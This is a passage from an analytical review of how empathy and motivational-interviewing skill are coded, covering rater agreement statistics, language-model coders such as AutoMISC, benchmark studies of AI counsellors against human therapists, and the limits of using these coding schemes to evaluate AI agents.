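VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A variance inflation factor (VIF) of 10 means that the other items predict 90% of the variation in one item's scores (R² = 0.9). In the experts' ratings, the VIF exceeded 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel validated nearly always thought it would also make them feel accepted and seen.

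A service that used all nine questions would therefore learn little more than it could from one or two. The overlap also means that the study's overall medians count similar questions several times, but this makes little difference. Without the six questions about how the person would feel, Gemini's median rises to 0.64 and the crowd's to 0.34.

### Why the crowd's scores were higher

The crowd's median kappa with the experts is 0.33 in the preprint's results and table, but 0.20 in its discussion. The crowd disagreed with the experts partly because it was more generous, giving higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. The models' ratings typically fell between the experts' and the crowd's, so a pass mark set by experts would be slightly too easy to reach if a model did the scoring.

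Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters reward good intentions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts called dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers and so more chances for disagreement.

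Some of the crowdworkers' apparent errors may come from having different instructions from the experts. In an EPITOME example, the experts rated a response as a weak interpretation, citing "Being alone is difficult". The crowdworker rated it as strong, citing "I reconnected with an old friend". The experts objected that this phrase doesn't directly communicate feelings. But EPITOME gives the top score for showing understanding through a similar experience, and the crowdworker had trained in its rules, so the crowdworker's rating may have followed them more closely.

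Overall, crowdworkers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other, even with training or averaging. In EPITOME, agreement between crowdworkers and experts on Explorations was only 0.51, compared with 0.76 between experts. In Lend an Ear, a median of three crowdworkers rated each conversation, and their average rating still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

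Lay people may be better at comparing replies than at scoring them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) report in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that participants reliably recognised responses that met expert criteria as more expressive of empathy. Someone can rank replies correctly and still score them all too high.

### What the seekers thought

The Perceived Empathy collection also includes ratings from the seekers, the people who had told their stories. On the six questions about how the reply made them feel, lay crowd raters agreed with the seekers more than experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11), although neither group agreed with them very closely.

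Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be an illusion. Seekers mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and the crowd also gave high scores. Consistently harsher scoring lowers weighted kappa, so the experts could have ranked the replies exactly as the seekers did and still got a low kappa. A correlation would help to show whether the crowd preferred the same replies as the seekers or only gave similarly high scores.

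If the difference is real, experts are measuring a skill that recipients don't value much or don't notice. That would fit the 1970s studies that Barrett-Lennard reviewed, in which judges' ratings of empathy correlated weakly with clients' ratings. In either case, a model's agreement with experts is weak evidence that recipients felt understood.

### Why F1 scores mislead

Researchers who test language-model judges often treat the experts' median rating as the correct answer and report an F1 score. For a yes-or-no code, precision is the share of the judge's "yes" marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the judge found. F1 combines them:

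F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 works well when there is a right answer, but on a graded scale it counts a 6 and a 1 as equally wrong when the rating should have been 7. It also tends to be lower on longer scales, where exact matches are rarer. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point scale but only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, even though their weighted kappas were higher on Perceived Empathy.

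Researchers can avoid this by splitting the scale into yes and no at a cut-off, but the result then depends on the cut-off they choose. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 across different cut-offs.

A judge can also get a high F1 without distinguishing between replies at all. If 95 of 100 replies are above the cut-off and the judge says "yes" to all 100, its precision is 95%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is about 97%, but its kappa is zero.

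### From hand coding to classifiers

For motivational interviewing, the main reason to use a model is to save coders' time. Coding a 20-minute segment by hand can take 85 minutes or more. At 85 minutes each, 100 segments would take one coder about 142 hours.

Researchers began trying to automate this work well before today's language models. Early programs used features of language that experts had chosen, or groups of words that tend to occur together. Researchers later trained neural networks on transcripts, but people first had to label those transcripts by hand, and a classifier trained on one kind of session might not work on another.

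The classifiers that Tanana and colleagues tested in 2016 had kappas above 0.50 for questions, information and affirmations, but between 0.30 and 0.50 for reflections, according to *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Because a language model can follow written definitions, researchers have started giving it the coding manual instead of labelled transcripts.

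### AutoMISC

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoMISC, a system that applies version 2.5 of the MISC. A language model splits each turn into utterances, assigns each utterance to a broad group, and then picks a detailed code from that group. There are six groups and 19 codes for counsellor utterances, and three groups (change talk, sustain talk and neutral) and 17 codes for client utterances.

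The model codes each utterance using some of the preceding conversation as context. The best set-up used GPT-4.1 with the three previous turns. Context helped mainly with coding the counsellor's utterances, because whether advice counts against a counsellor depends on whether the client has agreed to hear it. OpenAI's models took about two seconds to code each utterance.

The researchers tested AutoMISC on 821 utterances from ten conversations between smokers and a counselling chatbot. Four engineering students with no background in motivational interviewing supplied the codes that were treated as correct. They coded five conversations, spent two hours resolving disagreements with expert clinicians, and then coded five more. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, rose from 0.54 to 0.70 for the detailed counsellor codes and from 0.47 to 0.60 for the client codes. Some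 of this improvement may be due to differences between the two sets of conversations. Still, the improvement supports Kumar and colleagues' view that their experts would have agreed more after practising together.

An earlier report on the chatbot, *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), gives overall kappas of 0.68 for counsellor codes and 0.67 for client codes. It has the same number of utterances but describes the four annotators differently, as two expert clinicians and two non-experts.

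The table shows how often AutoMISC chose the right code, including on a second set of 1,924 utterances from other counselling transcripts:

| Test | Counsellor | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Broad groups, chatbot conversations | 82% | 88% |
| Detailed codes, chatbot conversations | 68% | 76% |
| Detailed codes, second set | 46% | 80% |

The results for the chatbot conversations are probably too optimistic, because Ali and colleagues had revised the prompts until they worked better on the same 821 utterances. On the second set, which had a more even mix of codes, accuracy held up on the client's codes but fell to 46% on the counsellor's, even though the researchers again reported the best of several set-ups.

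Benson, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Deliberate Practice*, report a similar result for a training chatbot that gives MITI scores. Its scores differed from experts' at first, but agreement became "high" after they revised the prompts. In their conference abstract, they give no coefficient and don't say whether they used new transcripts for the second test.

The 82% for broad groups also doesn't reflect a distinction that matters for empathy. AutoMISC puts complex reflections, such as a perceptive guess at what the client means, in the same group as affirmations and expressions of support, such as "I'm so sorry". Labelling one as the other therefore still counts as a match.

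In the detailed codes, AutoMISC confused simple and complex reflections. The students' agreed labels included 134 simple and 42 complex reflections. AutoMISC coded 31 of the simple reflections as complex and recognised only 19 of the complex ones. Complex reflections made up 24% of all reflections in the students' labels and 38% in AutoMISC's. The MITI threshold for "fair" is 40%, so AutoMISC's coding could make a counsellor who is well below the threshold appear close to it.

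The test provides almost no evidence of whether AutoMISC would catch bad practice, such as a counsellor arguing with clients. The students put only two of the chatbot's 580 utterances in the group for unsolicited advice, warnings, orders and confrontations, and AutoMISC got both right.

AutoMISC's client codes predicted changes in clients' confidence about quitting smoking. Ali and colleagues calculated how steeply each of 106 clients moved from sustain talk towards change talk during a session. This slope had a correlation of 0.28 with the change in confidence from before the session to a week later. The counsellor's reflection-to-question ratio had a correlation of only 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant. Confidence isn't the same as quitting, but the result is a reason to code the client's words as well as the counsellor's.

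### GPT-4.1 and two trained coders

Cardozo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a coder for a Colombian programme that uses motivational interviewing to prevent substance use among adolescents. Two psychologists certified in the programme coded 72 messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions in which a chatbot played the adolescent. GPT-4.1 coded the same messages using a prompt based on the coding manual. A message could receive more than one code.

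| Code | Kappa between the two people | GPT-4.1 with coder 1 | GPT-4.1 with coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Not categorised, such as greetings | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
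| Confrontations | 0.00 | Neither used the code | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a person on information, affirmations and open questions, but it marked no complex reflections, while the two human coders marked four and three. Percentage agreement hides this failure because nearly all the messages contained no complex reflections. GPT-4.1 agreed with coder 2 about complex reflections on 95.8% of messages, exactly as often as the two human coders agreed with each other.

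AutoMISC also used GPT-4.1 but made the opposite mistake, marking too many complex reflections. The prompts, languages and conversations all differed, and any of these might explain why the errors differed. A researcher who changes any of them needs to check the model against human raters again.

For each code, Cardozo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often the three coders used it, and they took this as support for their hypothesis that GPT-4.1 wasn't biased. With so few messages, though, the test could detect only very large differences. The difference wasn't significant even for complex reflections, a code the model never used.

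For each session, the coders also completed a checklist of 21 programme steps, such as explaining confidentiality or agreeing on a goal. GPT-4.1 agreed with one person (kappa 0.67) better than the two people agreed with each other (0.53), a result highlighted in the abstract. But its kappa with the other person was only 0.26, which brings its average to 0.47. In the second session, GPT-4.1 ticked 20 of the 21 steps, while the people ticked 16 and 17. Many of the disagreements were about risk assessment, where lenient rating could do the most harm.

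The researchers recommend that the model code messages first and flag difficult ones for people to review, and they stress that two sessions are only a proof of concept. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on the model flagging the right messages. If it never labels a message as a complex reflection, a person who checks only the flagged messages may not see the ones it missed. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest.

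### What averaging can fix

When raters disagree at random, averaging their scores helps because their errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters from *r*, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75. Five raters would give 0.83 and ten would give 0.91, so each extra rater adds less than the one before.

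The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If every rater scores one point too high, the average will also be one point too high, however many raters there are.

A bias that favours some replies over others is harder to detect. Suppose all raters overrate replies with stock phrases such as "I hear you". Their scores then vary for three reasons: real differences in quality, this shared bias, and each rater's own random errors. The table gives invented amounts of variance for each:

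| Source of variance | One rater | Average of 3 | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shared bias | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random error | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share due to real quality | 30% | 45% | 60% |

The reliability figures match the earlier example because a reliability statistic counts the raters' shared bias as real quality. Averaging three raters still raises the share of score variation that reflects real quality from 30% to 45%. But even with perfect reliability, 40% of the variation would come from the raters' shared preference for stock phrases.

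Language models are especially prone to this problem because they learn from similar text. Asking one model several times is even less useful if it repeats its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so agreement across ten runs would add almost no information. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) has a model compare several different readings of a client's speech before choosing a code. This can correct a mistake in one reading, but not a misunderstanding that affects them all.

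The three models seem to share a bias in rating Dismissing Emotions. They agreed with each other reasonably well on every question, with an alpha of at least 0.51, but on this one all three had very low agreement with the experts. Comparing the models only with each other would have made these ratings look acceptable. The experts could share a bias too, particularly the two who had trained together, and agreement among the three experts wouldn't reveal it.

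## How do AI systems score when their replies are coded?

The rules of a coding scheme don't depend on who wrote the reply, so researchers have started to score AI counsellors with schemes built for human ones. In a fixed-transcript test, they take a human therapist's past session, show a model everything up to one of the therapist's lines, and have it write that line instead. They do this for nearly every therapist line and leave the client's words unchanged. In a live test, a patient, a person playing a patient, or another language model responds to what the model writes.

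With fixed transcripts, every model replies to the same client at the same point in the conversation, and no patient has to read a bad reply. But the model's replies don't affect what the client says next. If the model lectures the client, the next line in the transcript is still the client's answer to the therapist. In a live test, a poor reply can make the conversation worse, but every model has a different conversation, and its score depends partly on who plays the client, as it did in the de-escalation tests with simulated users.

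### Ten models and an addiction psychiatrist

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, by Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues at a teaching hospital in Bengaluru, used two sets of fixed transcripts. The first set had 96 constructed conversations about alcohol or tobacco, based on training videos and on clients the team remembered. An addiction psychiatrist rewrote all the therapist's lines to be as good as she could make them, with no time limit. The second set had 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and 30 patients. The researchers recorded and transcribed these sessions and translated the ones in Hindi.

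They tested ten models available in May 2025 on the constructed set, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The prompt explained motivational interviewing at length and listed the signs of a successful session. At each point the model saw the human therapist's earlier replies but never its own, so the replies in a finished "model session" do not build on one another.

The coders were a clinical psychologist and the psychiatrist who had written the human lines in the constructed set. On 100 transcripts that both coded with the MITI, the ICC was 0.86 to 0.90 for the four global ratings and 0.94 for complex reflections, but only 0.55 for Giving Information and 0.42 for Seeking Collaboration. Most of these figures are high for the MITI, partly because the 100 transcripts included 15 deliberately bad sessions, which widened the spread of scores. In these sessions, Gemini was told to play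 a domineering counsellor who argues with the client. The ICC of 0.99 for Confront must come largely from them, because the models' ordinary replies contained no non-adherent behaviour.

On the constructed set, the models were weakest on the reflection-to-question ratio. Only Gemini and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had a median above 2, the MITI's threshold for "good". According to the abstract, all ten models were at least fair across the MITI's measures, but the results section lists two open models as exceptions. Grok and Gemini sometimes ranked above the psychiatrist, but she had the highest count of MI-adherent behaviours.

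The researchers then tried Gemini, Grok and Gemma on the real sessions, where the gap was much larger:

| Measure | Psychiatrist | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex reflections | 39% | 96% to 99% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |
| Sessions ranked first | 7 of 34 | Gemini alone: 26 of 34 |

A practising addiction psychiatrist scores one percentage point below the MITI's "fair" threshold for complex reflections, while the models score close to the maximum. Jha and colleagues call the models' percentage unnaturally high and suspect that the gap is partly an artefact of the coding scheme. A "yeah" can be the best response to a client in the middle of a story, but it receives no code under the MITI. The models' long replies also have more room for a complex reflection, and under the volley rule a single one is enough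 for a reply to be coded as complex.

In one session, a man whose father drank heavily says he didn't smoke or drink until he graduated because he was "more into sports". The psychiatrist says "Okay", and the man goes on to talk about hockey and badminton. The replies from all three models instead called this a deliberate choice, which he hadn't said, and Grok's added that it respected his determination. These replies would probably count as complex reflections because they add meaning. They may well be right, but he had no chance to correct them.

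The ranking penalized long replies, but too weakly to change the outcome. It averaged each model's rank on five equally weighted measures, one of which was brevity, so the size of the gaps between models did not count. A model that came first on the four MITI measures and third on brevity would still have an average rank of 1.4.

### Clients who answer someone else

In the same session, Gemini's replies replace the psychiatrist's, but the man's words stay the same. The psychiatrist asks, "You didn't want to do that yourself?" and the man answers, "No." Gemini's version replaces that question with a reply that calls the sight of his father drinking "a powerful and disturbing image", and the man's next word is still "No." A coder could easily think that he is rejecting the reflection, which would count against Gemini's empathy even though he was answering the psychiatrist's question.

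In other ways, the design probably favors the models. The man described his father's drinking because the psychiatrist had asked how it affected him, so the models could reflect a painful memory without having asked anything. Since the psychiatrist did much of the questioning, one would expect the models to have a high reflection-to-question ratio. A model that had to draw out the story itself would need to ask more questions.

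Fixed transcripts can therefore support a claim such as "given this conversation so far, Gemini's next reply contains a complex reflection more often than the psychiatrist's". They can't show whether the model would have reached that point in the conversation or what the client would have said next. Two of the MITI's four global ratings concern how the counsellor handles the client's talk for and against change, but in a fixed transcript the client is never responding to the model.

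In the conference abstract *Testing Empathy in Machines*, Rodrigues, Azenha and colleagues (2026) describe giving five older models one standard script about a client who is ambivalent about drinking less. With only one script, there is no way to tell how much of a model's result is due to that particular client.

A single reply may also give coders too little to judge. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three people with two years of counselling training scored 96 replies for "goal persistence", or keeping to the change goal. The average weighted kappa between pairs of coders was 0.13. One pair agreed fairly well (0.65), but another agreed less than chance would predict (−0.18). Persistence is hard to see in one reply because a counsellor who briefly leaves the goal alone may be about to return to it.

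Two automatic judges agreed with each other much better on goal persistence, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, but the study's judge reached only 0.38 with the human consensus. The three coders also compared pairs of replies, and their majority preferred the same reply as the judge in 76% of the pairs they could decide. That fits the earlier evidence that people compare replies more reliably than they score them.

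### Similarity to a human therapist

In a much larger fixed-transcript test, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite all 3,706 therapist turns from 154 counselling sessions. The sessions, some real and others role-plays or demonstrations, came from public videos and had passed a quality review based on the MITI. Nobody coded the model's replies with the MITI or any other scheme, so the results don't measure the model's skill at motivational interviewing.

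The researchers instead used two automated measures to compare each reply with what the therapist had said. The first, cosine similarity, represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The average was 0.29. The second, DeepEval, prompts a language model to score how well the reply fits the conversation, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.72.

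Both figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. A second human therapist given the same transcripts might also score 0.29, because there are many good ways to answer a client. Scoring replies taken at random from other sessions would give a baseline for unrelated replies. Teferra and colleagues had neither comparison, and they warn against treating their averages as clinical thresholds.

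The two scores were also uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.01). If both measured how well the model did a therapist's job, replies that scored high on one should tend to score high on the other. Suppose the therapist had written Reply B to the user who has stopped taking their tablets. A model that wrote an equally perceptive reply in different words would get a low cosine similarity, while one that repeated Reply B's words but got the complaint wrong might get a high one.

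The researchers' reading of the least similar replies is more informative. The therapists were often clarifying a point or ending the session, while the model kept reflecting and expressing empathy. The model also wrote much longer replies. Both scores fell slightly as sessions went on, by an average of 0.0005 per turn, or 0.05 over 100 turns. Teferra and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of long conversations, but therapists' replies may instead become harder to predict once a session has taken its own direction.

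They recommend that future studies add expert ratings and MITI codes. They also say that models may eventually help people more by learning directly from data than by following a framework such as the MITI. In that case, a low MITI score wouldn't necessarily mean a worse counsellor, and only clients' outcomes could show whether it did.

### Aimi, a novice and a script

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) tested a chatbot called Aimi in live conversations. Aimi runs on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each reply, the model assesses how far the session has progressed, plans a response suited to that stage, and then writes it, with a separate prompt for each step. This process is meant to keep the model from straying off course or giving advice too soon.

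Eighteen adults in Singapore each chatted for about 20 minutes with Aimi, with a human coach and with an older scripted chatbot that offers ready-made answers to click. They all played someone who doesn't exercise, although 12 of the 18 met the guidelines for physical activity. The human coach was a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. One expert coded every transcript with version 2.0 of the MISC, so there is no reliability figure. These are the median scores:

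| Measure | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Share of complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of questions that are open | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Behaviour consistent with motivational interviewing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Client's change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Empathy, rated by the expert (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
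| Empathy, rated by participants (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |

Aimi scored significantly higher than the novice only on open questions and change talk. Its higher scores for reflections could be due to chance. The row in which all three scored 100% doesn't help compare the coaches, because a fixed script can match a person's score by never arguing.

The change talk is the most interesting result because a fixed-transcript test could not have produced it, but it is hard to interpret. People who already exercise can easily think of reasons to do so. With the scripted chatbot, participants could only choose from preset answers, so the 67% partly reflects what its designers wrote. The order of the three chats also depended on when the human coach was available and wasn't properly balanced, so practice or boredom may have affected the scores.

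Participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between the coaches, but their comments did. They liked how Aimi followed what they said, but several found its reflections repetitive, long or robotic. One complained that the coach "repeated my sentences all the time". Others wanted suggestions instead of more questions, and one noted that even when asked for a suggestion, Aimi phrased it as a question.

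The researchers describe this as a conflict between fidelity and engagement. Aimi's ratio of 0.84 would be below the MITI's threshold for "fair", so Aimi would need more reflections relative to questions to meet it, but these users already found the amount of reflection excessive. The comparison is rough because the MISC counts every utterance. Adjusting Aimi to reach 2:1 might well improve the score and irritate more people.

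### Three Chinese models and 30 translated sessions

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, also ran live tests. They used GPT-4 to rewrite 2,040 Chinese counselling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing and trained three small open models on 2,000 of them. Jha and colleagues describe this as another study with fixed client lines, but that is true only of the rewriting. In the test, two of the researchers played clients from written profiles, each with a behaviour to change, the reasons behind it and a level of readiness. The clients were meant to become motivated only if the model got to those reasons. Each model had ten conversations.

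For comparison, the researchers took 30 sessions from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed counselling recordings, and translated them from English into Chinese. Two graduate students coded all 60 dialogues with the MITI. In training on four sample dialogues, their kappa with each other was 0.69 for behaviour codes. The study does not report their agreement on the 60 dialogues.

The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published averages and assume that the students coded whole dialogues:

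| Measure | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM-4 | Llama 3 (Chinese) | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Relational score | 3.61 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Share of complex reflections | 31% | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Average number of exchanges | 18.3 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Complex reflections per 10 exchanges | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
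| Persuade per 10 exchanges | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models come close to human counsellors overall but produce fewer complex reflections. The models did make fewer per dialogue on average, and complex reflections were a smaller share of all their reflections. But the human sessions were about three times as long, and the models made two to three times as many complex reflections per exchange. The difference in share is also uncertain, because the share varied so much between human sessions that their average has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Only ChatGLM's gap comes close to statistical significance.

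Adjusting for the length of replies can also hide how often models try to persuade clients, which counts as a fault. The researchers describe persuading as infrequent in both groups, but the models did it five to eight times as often per exchange as the human counsellors. The models' replies were about twice as long, so they persuaded roughly two to four times as often per word. The researchers tried to allow for length by measuring adherent behaviour as a share of all adherent and non-adherent behaviour, which was 72% to 78% for the models and 73% for the humans. But the models also affirmed clients far more often, which raises this share. Three affirmations and one attempt at persuasion give 75% whether they occur over 60 exchanges or five.

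The global ratings hardly distinguish between the models. All ten of ChatGLM's dialogues got 4 on all four scales, and the other two models also got 4 for Cultivating Change Talk every time. The models may really be that uniform, or the students may have given fluent, polite text a standard mark. Readers can't tell which, because the study gives no agreement figures for these dialogues.

### How much the design changes the score

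The three coded studies give very different pictures of the same two skills:

| Study | Who the client was | Reflections per question: model / human | Complex reflections: model / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, real sessions | Patients, with fixed lines | 2.8 to 8.7 / 1.2 | 96% to 99% / 39% |
| Hu and colleagues | Researchers, live | 1.1 to 1.3 / 1.4 | 24% to 31% / 37% |
| The Aimi study | Volunteers, live | 0.8 / 0.6 | 67% / 50% |

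The models make many more reflections per question in the fixed transcripts than in either live test. We would expect this if the human's questions had already drawn out the information the models needed, but the studies also used different models, prompts, languages and coders. The share of complex reflections differs less clearly between fixed and live tests, since Aimi's share is closer than the Chinese models' to that of the fixed-transcript models.

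Jha and colleagues also discuss two earlier live tests with lower scores. In a test by Kiuchi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus counselled a client played by Claude 3 Opus, in Japanese, and experts scored the counsellors between 2 and 3.5 on the MITI's global scales. In a test by Oster and colleagues, GPT-4o talked with human actors for 45 minutes and averaged 2.5 on the technical side and 2.7 on the relational side. Jha and colleagues, whose own study found scores above 4, suggest that the earlier scores were lower because of the language, the simpler prompts and the way the researchers generated the dialogues.

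Low scores in live tests are plausibly due in part to the client's ability to react, particularly over 45 minutes, because a model's earlier mistakes affect the rest of the conversation. But live testing doesn't always produce low scores, as the Chinese models show. None of these studies isolated the effect by giving one model the same prompt in both designs and having the same coders score the results.

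Live tests have a different weakness, which is that a language model or a role-player stands in for the client. Jha and colleagues used real patients' words partly because earlier research had found that language models made unrealistically agreeable clients. Human role-players react more naturally but have nothing at stake, and the researchers who played Hu's clients also knew that their own team had built the models. A good live score therefore shows that a model can keep up a session with a simulated client, but judging how it would do with real patients requires data from real patients.

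### What it means to beat the human

A model can outscore a human because its replies are good or because the human had a harder task. In the Bengaluru study, the leading models roughly matched a psychiatrist who had unlimited time to write, and easily outscored one who was talking to patients. The models had the same prompt in both comparisons. Differences between the transcripts may explain some of the change, but the most obvious difference is that the human replies were polished writing in the first comparison and ordinary speech in the second.

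The transcripts also leave out the psychiatrist's voice, but they omit nothing from the models' replies, which were only text. A model's 45-word reflection after every remark might not work in a consulting room, where the patient would have to listen to each one in full.

In Hu's study, only the human sessions were translated, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. A translator may flatten a subtle reflection into a repetition or turn a clumsy sentence into a good one, and nobody has measured the overall effect. The human sessions' empathy scores also varied widely, with a mean of 4.07 and a standard deviation of 1.11 on a scale that stops at 5, so the set probably includes some poor sessions. A model that matches the average isn't necessarily as good as the good counsellors.

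The human coach in the Aimi study had little training and had to type. Half of this coach's replies took more than 38 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for Aimi, and participants said the wait made them lose interest. The expert's median overall rating was 4 out of 7 for both coaches, which the researchers describe as average competence. They chose a novice because expert coaches are too scarce for a large service. This comparison makes sense if the alternative to a chatbot is a newly trained coach on a chat line, but it doesn't show that Aimi is as good as trained counsellors in general.

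Eighteen conversations with one coach measure that coach fairly well but provide little information about how much novices differ from one another. The psychiatrist's 34 sessions have the same limitation. A better baseline would be several counsellors of known training, typing to the same clients as the model under the same time limit. With enough counsellors, researchers could report where the model falls among them, which would be more useful than reporting that it beat one.

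### When the coder can guess

Coders who believe they are reading a machine's replies may score them lower because they seem insincere, or higher because they expect little of a machine. Jha and colleagues tested whether readers can tell AI replies from human ones. Two psychiatrists who hadn't done the coding read 288 of the constructed transcripts. A third of these had the human lines and the rest had Gemini's or Gemma's, and the psychiatrists knew the proportions. They labelled 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones as AI.

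The two psychiatrists correctly judged whether replies came from an AI 56% of the time. This is slightly better than the 52% or so expected from someone who said "AI" as often as they did, but at random. The study calls their score worse than chance because it puts chance at 67%, which is the score for answering "AI" every time. The psychiatrists' judgments agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.11), which suggests that the AI replies had no obvious distinguishing feature.

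This is good evidence about the constructed transcripts, where the human lines were also carefully written and about 20 words long. It doesn't cover the real sessions, where the models' advantage was clearest. In those sessions, the psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words and the models' were 27 or more, so a coder could tell most of the transcripts apart by length alone. Even in the constructed set, one of the two coders had written the human lines and might have recognised them, although the researchers concealed the therapist's identity.

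Hu and colleagues put all their dialogues in the same format and in random order, but admit that the students might still have guessed the source. The students had several clues, since the human sessions were longer, had shorter replies and were translations of speech.

None of the studies asked the coders themselves whether they thought a person or a machine had written the replies. Coders could easily record this after scoring each transcript. Researchers could then compare the scores of human replies that coders attributed to a machine with the scores of those they attributed to a person. A difference would suggest that the coders' beliefs affected the scores, although weaker human replies might also be more likely to be mistaken for a machine's. Giving coders the same transcript, labelled as human for some and as machine for others, would separate the two explanations.

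## Can these instruments serve as evaluation rubrics for AI agents?

A company that uses a coding scheme to choose, supervise or train an AI agent will act on the scores, whereas a researcher who finds a weakness in the scheme can discuss it in the paper. The company therefore needs to know how much error it can tolerate, which depends on how it uses the scores.

### Comparing, monitoring and training

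To compare two systems, a company needs an accurate difference between their average scores, but the scores for single conversations can be quite rough. Suppose conversation scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, including rater error. With 100 conversations per system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/100), or about 0.11, so a gap of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. A rater who marks everything half a point too low does not affect the comparison, because both systems lose the same amount. Errors that favour one system can distort it. For example, a rater may prefer long replies when one system writes longer ones.

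For monitoring, the company needs to judge individual conversations against a fixed standard, and the faults it is looking for are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a dismissive reply, and a language-model judge catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 80 real cases and 495 false ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. That may be acceptable if staff read the flagged conversations, but not if the system acts on flags automatically. If the judge's supplier updates the model, the judge may also become stricter or more lenient, which would change the number of flags even if the agent hasn't changed.

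Training an agent on a score is the most demanding use, because training makes high-scoring replies more common whatever earned them the score. In the invented example from the section on rater agreement, all raters liked stock phrases, and those phrases accounted for 40% of the variation in scores even after averaging very many raters. If a company trained its agent on the top-scoring replies, about 40% of their score advantage over the average reply would come from stock phrases. That share could grow with further training if stock phrases are easier to learn than understanding. Training therefore needs a score that stays accurate for kinds of replies no rater has seen, which ordinary reliability studies don't test.

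Coding schemes still have advantages over asking a judge to rate empathy from 1 to 10. They define behaviours, so a developer can see that an agent asks too few questions and can dispute a score by pointing to a rule. For many codes, researchers have also published how closely human raters agree and how human helpers score, so a developer can compare the judge with the raters and the agent with the helpers. Kumar and colleagues argue that judges checked against experts in this way could support oversight of companion chatbots. Moyers and colleagues intended the MITI for clinical trials, for giving practitioners feedback and for helping to select people for training or jobs, and the last two uses are similar to improving and choosing an agent. But the published figures come from particular raters, clients and kinds of conversation, so a company has to measure reliability again in its own setting.

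### Conversations without a change goal

Moyers and colleagues warn that the MITI may not suit sessions without a specific change goal, and most people who open a chatbot have no such goal; they want an answer or a draft. Inventing a goal can be worse than having none. If a company decided that an angry customer's change goal was to calm down, the agent would score higher on the Softening Sustain Talk scale for steering away from the customer's reasons for being angry, even though those reasons are the substance of the complaint.

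As with peer support, though, some of the MITI's codes still work without a change goal, particularly the Empathy rating and the counts of reflections and questions. EPITOME, Lend an Ear and Verbal Person Centeredness don't require one.

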